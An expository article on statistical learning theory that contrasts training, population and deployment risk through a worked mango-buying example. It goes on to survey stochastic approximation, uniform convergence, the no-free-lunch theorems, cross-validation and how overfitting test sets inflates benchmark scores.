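# Empirical training risk and population risk on the deployment distribution

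## Loss on the training sample, loss on new data, loss in use

In machine learning, a training program fits a predictive model to examples. It starts with more or less arbitrary values for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), measures the model's error on the examples, and changes the parameters to reduce that error. The average error on those examples is the *empirical risk*, which practitioners usually call the training loss. The people who run the program already have the answers for those examples and want low error on cases whose answers nobody has yet. The expected error on a new case from the same source is the *population risk*. If the model is then used under different conditions, such as at another hospital or a few years later, its expected error there is the *deployment risk*.

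Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, is largely about how loss on the training sample relates to loss on new data. A separate literature, on distribution shift, covers how loss on new data relates to loss in use.

### Model, loss and sample

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the setting with the example of buying mangoes at the market in Groningen. A buyer has tried some mangoes, recorded the colour and softness of each and whether it was good, and wants to predict whether the next one will be good. A *model* is a function from what the buyer can observe to a prediction. A *learning algorithm* takes in the buyer's records and returns a model.

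A simpler version of the problem makes the calculations easier. Suppose the buyer can neither see nor touch the fruit, so the model has no inputs. It predicts the same number *a*, between 0 and 1, for every mango. The outcome *y* is 1 if the mango turns out good and 0 otherwise.

A *loss* is a rule that scores each pair of prediction and outcome, with higher scores for worse predictions. This example uses the squared loss, (a − y)². With a = 0.4, the loss is 0.36 for a good mango and 0.16 for a bad one. For classifiers that must choose a label, a common choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

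The *sample* S is the list of training examples, here ten mangoes, of which four were good. The *source distribution* P is the probability distribution that the examples come from. The usual assumption is that each example is an independent draw from P. Sterkenburg and colleagues remark that this is already a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. At the first market, 70% of the mangoes are good, so y = 1 has probability 0.7 under P. About one in 21 samples of this size would have four or fewer good mangoes, so the buyer was unlucky, but not extremely so. The *deployment distribution* Q describes the examples that the model is used on. Here, the buyer moves to a second market, where only 20% of the mangoes are good.

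### Three averages of the same loss

For a model f, a loss ℓ and a sample of n examples, the three risks are

$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The first is an average over a list. The other two are expectations, which are averages over everything that could turn up, weighted by probability. Names vary a good deal between texts. In the university course notes *Setup; ERM*, Sutherland (2023) calls R_P the "risk", "population loss" or "true loss", and R_S the "sample loss" or "training loss".

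For the one-number model all three take the same form. If a share m of the outcomes are ones, the average squared loss of the prediction a is

$$m(1-a)^2 + (1-m)a^2 = (a-m)^2 + m(1-m).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on a, and it is zero when a equals m, the share of good mangoes. Each risk is therefore lowest when a equals its own share, which is 0.4 in the sample, 0.7 under P and 0.2 under Q.

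| Prediction | R_S (ten mangoes tried) | R_P (first market) | R_Q (second market) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4, best for the sample | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a = 0.7, best for the source | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| a = 0.2, best for deployment | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

In the first two rows, 0.4 has a lower training risk than 0.7 but a higher population risk. At the second market, 0.7 has about twice the deployment risk of 0.4, even though 0.7 is the best possible answer for the first market and 0.4 came from a sample of only ten mangoes. The estimate from the sample did better by chance, because sampling error happened to move it towards the conditions at the second market. Nine good mangoes in ten would have moved it the other way, to a = 0.9, with a deployment risk of 0.65.

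### Why only the first can be calculated

The last two columns can be filled in only because the example stipulates the figures 0.7 and 0.2. A real buyer with ten mangoes and a notebook can compute R_S by adding up the ten losses, which come to 2.4 for a = 0.4, and dividing by ten, but cannot compute R_P because its formula contains a probability that the buyer does not know.

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) gives the standard statement of the problem. The goal is to minimize the risk, but the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is unknown, and the training set is the only available information. Vapnik therefore minimizes the empirical risk instead, a principle called *empirical risk minimization*. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) starts from the same problem, that nobody can calculate the expected risk directly when the true distribution is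 unknown. A buyer who knew P well enough to calculate R_P would already know that 70% of the mangoes are good, and could write down a = 0.7 without tasting any.

If a prediction is fixed before anyone looks at the sample, R_S is an unbiased estimate of R_P. For the prediction a = 0.7, the loss is 0.09 on each good mango and 0.49 on each bad one, and R_P is 0.21. The average loss over ten mangoes typically differs from R_P by about 0.06, and over ten thousand by about 0.002.

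The trouble is that a learning algorithm picks its model after seeing the data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points to exactly this: the same sample serves both to fit the model and to judge it. The mango case is simple enough to show the size of the resulting bias. Write p for the true share of good mangoes, and let the buyer always predict the share found in the sample. Averaged over all the samples of size n that could have turned up, the two risks of the fitted number are

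$$\mathbb{E}[R_S] = p(1-p)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_P] = p(1-p)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right).$$

With p = 0.7 and n = 10, these come to 0.189 and 0.231. The training risk is therefore lower than the population risk by 0.042 on average, even though every mango was drawn at random from the same population. The gap arises because the fitted number depends on chance variation in its own sample, which will differ in the next ten mangoes.

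Researchers therefore estimate the population risk from examples that were not used to fit the model. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026), for example, uses the average loss on an independent test set as a proxy for the population risk in its experiments. This is still an average over a finite sample, and it estimates R_P only if the sample comes from P. Estimating R_Q the same way requires labelled examples from Q, which may not be available before the model is deployed.

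### Two steps from training to use

The distance from the number on the training program's screen to the number that matters in use splits into two parts:

$$R_Q - R_S = (R_Q - R_P) + (R_P - R_S).$$

The second bracket is the *generalization gap*, the change in risk between the examples in the sample and new examples from the same source. The first bracket is the effect of *distribution shift*, the change in risk between that source and the place of use. The equation holds for any model, any sample and any pair of distributions, because it only adds and subtracts R_P.

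For a = 0.4 the split is −0.04 = −0.10 + 0.06. The model's risk is 0.06 higher on new mangoes from the first market than on the ten it came from, and the change of market then lowers it by 0.10. Someone who compared only training risk with deployment risk would see a difference of 0.04 and conclude that little had changed. For a = 0.7 the split is 0.08 = 0.20 − 0.12. Here the generalization gap is negative, because that prediction fit the ten mangoes unusually badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues and Zhao both define the gap as an absolute value, which is convenient for proving bounds but hides its sign.

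The brackets are kept apart because different remedies reduce them. More examples from the source shrink the generalization gap. As the number of mangoes from the first market grows, the share of good ones in the sample settles at 0.7, the buyer's prediction settles there too, and R_S and R_P meet at 0.21. The other bracket does not shrink but settles at 0.20, which brings the deployment risk to 0.41. The buyer who stopped at ten mangoes had a deployment risk of 0.20, so a million more examples from the first market would have roughly doubled the loss at the second.

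Zhao writes the same step as R_Q = R_P plus a "price of changing distributions", and stresses that classical generalization theory controls only the difference between empirical and population risk under P. The chapter's examples are a medical model moved from one hospital to another, a vision system given a new camera, and a language model deployed to new users and under new laws. The size of that added term depends on how P and Q differ, which a sample from P alone cannot show.

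The shift bracket can be divided further, but the size of each part can depend on the order of the steps. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on models that predict the safety of computer-generated drug candidates, splits the difference between target risk and observed risk into three brackets, one for a change in which candidates the generator proposes, one for a change in the context that determines the outcomes, and one for selection. Introducing the first two changes in the opposite order gives an equally valid identity with the same selection term, but the amounts in the first two brackets differ if the changes interact. A statement such as "most of the loss came from the new context" can therefore depend on which order was used.

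### Excess risk

A population risk of 0.30 is hard to interpret without knowing how low it could have been. Three in ten mangoes at the first market are bad, and the buyer cannot inspect them, so every prediction has some expected loss. The lowest achievable population risk is 0.21, at a = 0.7. A model's *excess risk* is its population risk minus the lowest population risk that any predictor could reach. For a = 0.4 it is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, which equals (0.4 − 0.7)², and for a = 0.7 it is zero.

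Excess risk and the generalization gap measure different things. A buyer who always answers a = 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on every mango, good or bad. All three risks are therefore 0.25 for any sample and any market, so both brackets of the identity are zero. This model's training risk perfectly predicts its performance in any market, but the model is useless for telling one market from another, and its excess risk at the first market is 0.04.

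The words "any predictor" in the definition matter once there is something to observe. Suppose the buyer can look at the colour after all, half the mangoes at the first market are brown and half green, and 90% of the brown ones and 50% of the green ones are good. Overall, 70% are still good. A predictor that predicts 0.9 for brown and 0.5 for green has a population risk of 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. This is the lowest risk any predictor can achieve using colour, so always predicting 0.4 has an excess risk of 0.13. Of that, 0.09 arises because 0.4 differs from the best single number, 0.7, and 0.04 because no single number can make use of colour.

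Sutherland measures excess error against the best model in the chosen class, here the class of single numbers, and so would count only the 0.09, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call the estimation error. Sampling more mangoes reduces this error but not the remaining 0.04, which the buyer can remove only by switching to a richer class of models.

### Which of the three is the objective?

A training program calculates loss on the training sample, but the people who run it care about loss in use, or at least loss on new data. Textbooks vary in how they describe this. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* says the goals of optimization and deep learning are "fundamentally different", because optimization reduces the training error while deep learning is meant to reduce the error on new data. It illustrates this with two invented curves, a smooth one for the risk and a bumpier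 one for the empirical risk. The risk is lowest near 1.1 and the empirical risk near 1.0, so a program that minimizes the empirical risk slightly misses the minimum of the risk.

*Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes minimizing the population risk as the general goal of machine learning, but says that in practice optimization targets the empirical risk because the distribution is practically always unknown. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the parameters after each example or small batch. *Lectures on optimization* (2026), from a month earlier, says this method can be viewed as minimizing the population risk *directly*.

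People who know the mathematics give both descriptions, but the two refer to different quantities. When the buyer settles on 0.4, the only figure in the notebook is 0.24. The average loss will be 0.30 on future mangoes from the first market and 0.20 on those from the second. The buyer will never calculate either number. Which of the three was the training objective?

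## 1951 to 1971: two ways to lower a risk that cannot be computed

The buyer cannot calculate R_P but can still lower it, and between 1951 and 1971 mathematicians worked out two ways to do so. *Stochastic approximation* adjusts the prediction a little after each new mango and never uses that mango again. Empirical risk minimization keeps the whole notebook and picks the prediction that fits it best, but it takes a theorem to connect that fit with future mangoes. Both methods give 0.4 on the ten mangoes in the example, but the arguments behind them differ and fail under different conditions.

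### Stochastic approximation

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, were not writing about learning machines. They considered an experimenter who sets a level x, for instance a dose, and observes a noisy response y. The average response M(x) rises with x. The experimenter does not know the function M, and wants the level at which it equals some target α. Robbins and Monro's rule for choosing the next level is

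$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(\alpha - y_n).$$

The level moves up after a response below the target and down after a response above it, and the step size a_n controls how far. One of their applications is finding the dose at which a given share of subjects respond, when the experimenter sees only whether each subject responded.

The step sizes have to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{n} a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_{n} a_n^2 < \infty.$$

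The first condition lets the level move as far as necessary from any starting guess. The second makes the effect of the noise die out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both. Robbins and Monro proved that, with such steps and under restrictions on the responses that they called severe, the mean squared distance between x_n and the right level goes to zero.

In learning, a model parameter takes the place of the dose, and the slope of R_P takes the place of M. The target is zero, because the slope is zero where the risk is lowest. What remains is to find a noisy response whose average is the slope of R_P, and the loss on a single new example provides one. Write θ for the parameters, z for an example (input and outcome together) and ∇ for the *gradient*, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. If there are finitely many possible examples, R_P(θ) is the sum of P(z)ℓ(θ, z) over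 all of them. The probabilities do not depend on θ, so differentiating term by term leaves them as they are:

$$\nabla R_P(\theta) = \nabla \sum_z P(z)\,\ell(\theta, z) = \sum_z P(z)\,\nabla \ell(\theta, z) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\nabla \ell(\theta, z)].$$

For continuous outcomes the sum becomes an integral, and the middle step needs a reasonably smooth loss. The gradient on one random example is therefore an *unbiased estimate* of the gradient of R_P, meaning that it is correct on average even though any single draw is usually wrong.

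At the first market, with a = 0.4, the slope of the squared loss is 2(a − y), which is −1.2 for a good mango and 0.8 for a bad one. The average of these, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, is −0.6, which equals the slope of R_P at 0.4, 2(0.4 − 0.7). The buyer can get this slope on average without knowing the 0.7, because good mangoes turn up at that rate.

During training the parameters are not fixed, since they depend on the earlier examples. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the version that covers this case:

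$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t) \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}] = \nabla R_P(\theta_t).$$

Here θ_t depends only on the examples before z_t, and z_t is independent of them. Given those examples, θ_t is fixed, so the derivation above applies to it.

For the mango buyer, a step size of 1/t (with the factor 2 absorbed into it) gives

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{t}(y_t - a_{t-1}),$$

which is the running mean of the outcomes so far. After the ten mangoes it is 0.4. If the buyer keeps buying fresh ones at the same market, the expected prediction after t mangoes is 0.7 − 3/t, which is 0.67 after a hundred and 0.697 after a thousand. The step-size conditions matter even in this small problem. With a constant step of 0.1 the prediction never settles, and stays typically about 0.1 away from 0.7. With steps of 1/t², which shrink too fast, a buyer whose first mango was bad would end up at 0.35 on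 average, however many mangoes followed.

In *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, Bengio (2012) applied the same derivation to neural networks. He imagined a process that collects text and images from the web and feeds them to a learner as they arrive, which is close to how developers later trained many language models. He concluded that learners given a stream of non-repeating data "really optimize" generalization error, R_P, though perhaps not in the best possible way.

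### Independent draws from P, each used once

The conclusion requires the examples to be independent. If a stallholder sells mangoes crate by crate, and each crate comes from a single orchard, the next mango will resemble the last few. Its expected gradient, given those few, is no longer the gradient of R_P. Bengio treats independence as a simplification and says that real streams have this kind of serial correlation.

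The examples also have to come from P, because the method follows the gradient of the risk on whichever distribution supplies them. A buyer who applied the same rule to fresh mangoes from the second market would approach 0.2 and lower R_Q.

Finally, the buyer can use each example only once. Suppose the buyer stops at ten mangoes and goes through the notebook again. The prediction is now 0.4 because four of the ten were good. A random entry in the notebook is therefore a good mango with probability 0.4, not 0.7, and the expected slope is 0.4 × (−1.2) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The slope of R_P at 0.4 is still −0.6, but more passes through the notebook would leave the prediction at 0.4 instead of moving it towards 0.7.

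Repeated draws estimate the gradient of R_S. Every line of the derivation still holds if we replace P with a distribution that gives each notebook entry probability 1/10, and R_P with R_S. For this reason, Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien treat the two cases in one framework. They say the two processes diverge at roughly n steps for n examples. This applies to random draws with replacement, but people usually go through the data in a shuffled order and then start again. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, points out that the standard theory does not cover this, because the next step then depends on earlier steps as well as the current parameters.

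For the mango buyer a second pass is only a waste of time, but it can do real damage. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima, and allowed them to have sharp corners. One pass over n examples with steps of about 1/√n brings the excess risk down to the order of 1/√n, which is the best guarantee possible in this setting. Vansover-Hager and colleagues constructed problems in which one further pass with the same step size can leave an excess risk that does not shrink with n at all. From the end of the second pass, their worst-case excess risk after T steps of size η is, up to constants and a ceiling,

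$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt{T}.$$

With η = 1/√n and T = 2n, the second term is √2 for every n. They attribute the change to memorization. After a full pass the parameters can encode the whole training set, whereas during the first pass they cannot depend on examples not yet seen. The results rule out extending the one-pass guarantee to two passes without further assumptions. They do not predict what a second pass will do in an ordinary training run, because they are worst cases, with more than 500 parameters per training example and a loss designed to make training fail.

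### Uniform convergence

Empirical risk minimization lets the buyer reuse the notebook freely, but choosing and judging a model on the same sample introduces bias. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, worked out when that bias is small enough to ignore. They had a draft of the results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968 in a three-page note, which Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, credits with "the true beginnings of Statistical Learning Theory".

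By the law of large numbers, the frequency of a single event approaches its probability as the sample grows. A learner, however, compares many models on the same sample and keeps the winner, so the frequencies have to be close to the probabilities for all the models at once. Take the event "model f gives the wrong label". Its frequency in the sample is R_S(f) under the zero-one loss, and its probability is R_P(f). A class of models F has *uniform convergence* if, for every ε > 0,

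$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in F}|R_S(f) - R_P(f)| > \varepsilon\Big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

where the supremum is the largest gap anywhere in the class.

For a finite class this takes two steps to prove. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded values can stray from its expectation. For one model, fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(|R_S(f) - R_P(f)| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

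The second step is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With N models, the probability that any of them has a gap above ε is therefore at most 2N times the same exponential. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a million models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(2N/δ) is about 17.5 and the margin of error ε is about 0.03. For a single model, ε would be 0.014. Considering a million times as many models only about doubles the margin, because ε depends on the logarithm of N. The number of examples has a stronger effect. With 100 instead of 10,000, the margin for the million models is 0.30.

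Suppose every gap in the class is at most ε. Let f̂ be the model with the lowest training risk and f* the one with the lowest population risk. Then

$$R_P(\hat f) \le R_S(\hat f) + \varepsilon \le R_S(f^*) + \varepsilon \le R_P(f^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The middle inequality holds because no model in the class fits the sample better than f̂. In the example, the chosen model is within 0.06 of the best of the million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, derive a similar bound for the average over samples, √(ln N / 2n), which is 0.026 here.

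These bounds hold for every P, including the worst one, so they are very loose on small samples. If the mango buyer chooses among the eleven predictions 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the formula gives a margin of 0.55 after ten mangoes, while the actual gap for a = 0.4 was 0.06.

### Infinitely many models

Most classes of interest are infinite, so N is useless as a measure of their size. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted how many different labellings a class can produce on r points, and took the largest count over all choices of the points. They called this the *growth function*. Suppose the buyer can feel the softness of a mango and uses models of the form "good if the softness is at most s". There are infinitely many values of s, but ten mangoes in order of softness leave only eleven places to put the cut, so these models can label them in at most eleven ways.

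The proof rests on a trick with a second sample. If some model's frequency of error is far from its probability, it will probably also be far from its frequency in another sample of the same size. It is therefore enough to compare two samples, and on 2n points even an infinite class produces only finitely many labellings. A union bound over those labellings gives, for n ≥ 2/ε²,

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in F}|R_S(f) - R_P(f)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8},$$

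where m is the growth function. For the softness rule m(2n) = 2n + 1, and 10,000 examples give a margin of about 0.11 with 95% confidence.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved that the growth function either equals 2^r for every r or grows no faster than a power of r. In the second case the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than the growth function grows, so the bound goes to zero. Which case holds depends on what later authors named the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the softness rule, since no cut can make the softer of two mangoes good and the harder one bad. It is 3 for straight lines on a chart of colour against softness. Sterkenburg and colleagues state the resulting theorem for classifiers, which is that a class has uniform convergence, at a rate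 that holds for every P, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

The VC dimension is often close to the number of parameters, but not always. Networks built from sine functions have infinite VC dimension even with a single hidden unit (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023, *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*).

### Choosing the size of the class

A small class of models keeps the gap between training risk and population risk small, but even its best model may be poor, which is *underfitting*. A large class probably contains a better model, but training is more likely to pick one that fits the accidents of the sample, which is *overfitting*. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed *structural risk minimization* in a 1974 book to balance the two. The user arranges the models in a sequence of ever larger classes before seeing the data, then picks the model with the lowest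 sum of training risk and a penalty. The penalty is the margin of error for the smallest class that contains the model.

Suppose there are three nested classes, 10,000 examples and an overall confidence level of 95%, with the 5% failure probability split equally among the classes. The training risks below are invented, and the penalties come from the finite-class formula.

| Models in the class | Lowest training risk | Penalty | Sum |
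|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.219 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| 10^100 | 0.08 | 0.108 | 0.188 |

Empirical risk minimization over the largest class would select the model with training risk 0.08, whose population risk could be as high as 0.188. Structural risk minimization selects the model with training risk 0.12 because its population risk is guaranteed to be at most 0.150. For the large neural networks of the 2010s, the penalty alone is greater than 1, so adding it to the training risk gives no useful bound on population risk.

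### Two routes to the same risk

Gerbelot and colleagues compare the two methods on linear predictors with a convex loss. Stochastic approximation follows noisy gradients of R_P without using R_S. Each step uses a fresh example, so the number of steps cannot exceed the number of examples. Empirical risk minimization can take as many steps as computing resources allow, but they only bring R_S closer to its minimum, and the remaining gap between R_S and R_P depends on the sample size and the class. With n examples, both methods reach a population risk within order 1/√n of that of the best predictor in the class.

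Stochastic approximation can lower R_P without fitting the sample, so the gradient argument is not just another way of describing a good fit. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs convex problems in which a single pass reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n, while the training risk stays above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. Each step moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on all the earlier examples but almost never on new ones, so the finished model does poorly on its training examples and well on new ones. The construction is extremely artificial and needs a number of parameters exponential in n, which Vansover-Hager and colleagues later reduced to roughly proportional to n. Even so, one such problem is enough to show that the method does not need low training risk to lower R_P.

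The two routes also have different gaps. Uniform convergence covers every model in the class, so it holds for any search method and for non-convex losses, but it does not provide a way to find a model with low R_S. The unbiased-gradient argument needs no limit on the size of the class. It also holds for non-convex losses, but there it guarantees only that each step has the right direction on average, and the parameters may settle at a point where the slope of R_P is zero but the risk is far from its lowest.

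### What the no-free-lunch theorems take away

All these guarantees hold whatever P is. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to cast doubt on this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with a person who predicts on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including rules that predict the opposite of whatever happened before.

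Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every history the same probability assumes that the past carries no information about the future, and nobody has to accept that assumption. The uniform-convergence bound holds even if the assumption is true. With a million models, each wrong half the time, and 10,000 examples, the lowest training error will be at least 0.47 with 95% confidence, so the user can see that no model in the class works.

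A weaker result holds without the averaging. For any learning rule, there is some P on which it does badly even though a perfect predictor exists. Gerbelot and colleagues show that, with two labels, the expected error can be at least 1/2 − n/(2K), where K is the number of possible inputs. With 10,000 examples and a million possible inputs, that is 0.495. This is consistent with the finite-class bound, because a class sure to include the perfect predictor would have to contain all 2^1,000,000 labellings of the inputs. The bound's margin would then be 5.9, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

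The theorems rule out any guarantee that the class contains a good model. That assurance has to come from knowledge of the problem, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe empirical risk minimization as a procedure with two inputs, the data and the class. If the class is small enough for the sample, the procedure provably comes close to the best model in the class, whereas picking the model with the highest training error would provably come close to the worst. Stochastic approximation has the same limit, because it cannot remove the 0.04 of excess risk that comes from ignoring colour, however many fresh mangoes it uses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find the separation of procedure and class harder to maintain for neural networks, because the class can represent almost any function and the training method strongly influences which well-fitting model results.

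## Held-out data as an estimate of population risk, from 1974

For large neural networks, the margin from uniform convergence is too wide to be useful, so practitioners mostly keep some examples out of training and average the finished model's loss on them. Those examples were not used to choose the model, so the bound for a single model fixed in advance applies, however large the model class is.

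### One held-out set

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 held-out examples right. If the examples are independent draws from P, the standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003,$$

or 0.3 percentage points. The accuracy on new examples from the same source is therefore very probably between 89.4% and 90.6%. The number of parameters does not enter the calculation. With only 100 held-out examples the standard error would be 3 points.

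Public contests work this way too. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) quotes the statistician David Donoho's description of such contests, in which competitors get a public training set and submit prediction rules, and a referee scores the rules on test data that the competitors never see.

### Cross-validation

Held-out examples cannot be used to fit the model, which is a problem for someone with only ten mangoes. *K-fold cross-validation* splits the data into K equal parts and trains K times, leaving out a different part each time. The estimate is the average loss on the parts left out. When each part is a single example, the method is called *leave-one-out*. Mervyn Stone used it in his classic paper *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (1974), both to choose between predictors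 and to estimate how well they would do.

If the mango buyer leaves out one of the four good mangoes, three of the remaining nine are good, so the prediction is 1/3 and its squared loss on the omitted mango is 0.444. Leaving out a bad mango gives a prediction of 4/9 and a loss of 0.198. The average loss over all ten is 0.296, compared with a training risk of 0.24 and a population risk of 0.30.

The close match is luck. With seven good mangoes in ten, leave-one-out would have given 0.259, although the buyer's prediction would have been exactly right and its population risk only 0.21. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) prove for any architecture, loss and optimizer that the cross-validation estimate, when averaged over samples, equals the expected population risk of the same procedure trained on the smaller sample. For the mango buyer, that expected risk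 is 0.233 with nine mangoes, compared with 0.231 with ten. The result holds because all the examples are independent draws from P, so the one left out is statistically equivalent to a new example for the model trained on the others.

Dominitz and Manski object that K-fold validation and contests evaluate a method using only the one training sample that was drawn, and rely on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. They would evaluate each method over all the samples that could have been drawn and all the populations the user considers possible, including populations that differ from the one the data came from. They favour the method whose worst shortfall from the best choice is smallest, but acknowledge that this is often hard to compute. Their objection about samples matters more for comparing learning methods than for using one trained model, because a separate held-out set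 estimates that model's own risk. Their objection about the future applies in both cases, since held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples.

### Choosing by the held-out score

A developer who scores 1,000 models on the held-out set and keeps the best one has selected and judged a model on the same examples, so the winning score is too high on average. If the developer fixed all 1,000 models before seeing any scores, the finite-class argument limits the damage, with the held-out set in place of the training set. The one-sided margin, before any allowance for confidence, is

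$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000}{2 \times 10{,}000}} = 0.0186,$$

or about 1.9 points, six times the standard error of a single score. Demanding 95% confidence raises it to 2.2 points. These are upper limits. If all the models were 90% accurate and made unrelated errors, the best of them would score about 91%. Real models share many of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller still.

Developers often choose this way using the same data on which they report results. The official ImageNet training example for PyTorch, a widely used software library, evaluates the model after every pass through the training data and keeps the version with the best score on the validation images, which commonly serve as the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this inflates results. For each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks,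 they did 30 runs, each trying 30 random settings of the learning rate, random seed and other *hyperparameters* (choices made outside the gradient updates), and so trained 36,000 models in total. In each run they picked one setting by validation score and another by test score, then compared the test scores of the two.

Tuning on the test set instead of validation data raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language dataset. In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every architecture was tuned on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two. When a test-tuned model was compared with rivals tuned on validation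 data, its rank changed in 18 of the 40 combinations.

### Scores that influence later models

The 1.9-point limit applies to a list of models fixed in advance. Developers usually look at one score before deciding what to train next, and this *adaptive reuse* can cause much larger errors. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack that requires no knowledge of the task.

Suppose the 10,000 test examples have yes-or-no labels, and a contestant submits 1,000 rules that guess at random. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The contestant reverses every rule that scored below 50%, which raises their average score to about 50.4%, and combines the rules by majority vote. With 1,000 votes that are each right with probability 0.504, the majority is right on about 60% of the test examples. It is still right on only half of new examples, so the test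 score is ten points too high. For k submissions and n test examples, this error grows roughly as √(k/n)/π, much faster than the √(ln k / 2n) for a fixed list of rules.

A remedy is to limit the information in the scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) sets out the argument for this. Once the training data and random seeds are fixed, the final model can depend on the held-out examples only through the feedback. A union bound over every possible feedback history therefore covers every possible final model, including those chosen adaptively. An exact score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so 1,000 submissions allow 10,001^1000 histories, and the resulting margin of error is 68 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

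Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set amount. If that amount is three points, the random rules would almost never produce a second release, so the contestant would not know which ones to reverse. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues instead proposed letting analysts study the training data freely but query the held-out set only through a program. If the answers from the two sets roughly agree, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. Only queries that produce a disagreement count toward the limit.

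### The rebuilt test sets of 2019

By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years, mostly without such protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for both datasets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain the CIFAR-10 drops, because the new test set has 2,000 images, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points for a model with 90% accuracy.

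Adaptive reuse might have caused the drop in accuracy, since the voting attack also produces a ten-point error. Recht and colleagues instead attributed the drop to small changes in the data, concluding that the new images were slightly harder despite the effort to match the originals. The models ranked almost the same on the new images, and the relation between old and new accuracy was roughly linear. A gain on the old images came with a larger gain on the new ones. If developers had been fitting the old test images, later gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones.

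The preserved ranking is the weaker part of this argument. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning every model on the test set raises all the scores by similar amounts, so the ranking could survive some inflation. The larger gains on new images are harder to reconcile with overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues also ran their selected CIFAR-10 models on the rebuilt set, where those tuned on test data scored the same, within noise, as those tuned on validation data. However, they used thirty random trials, a much weaker search than years of competition, and did not test methods that use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

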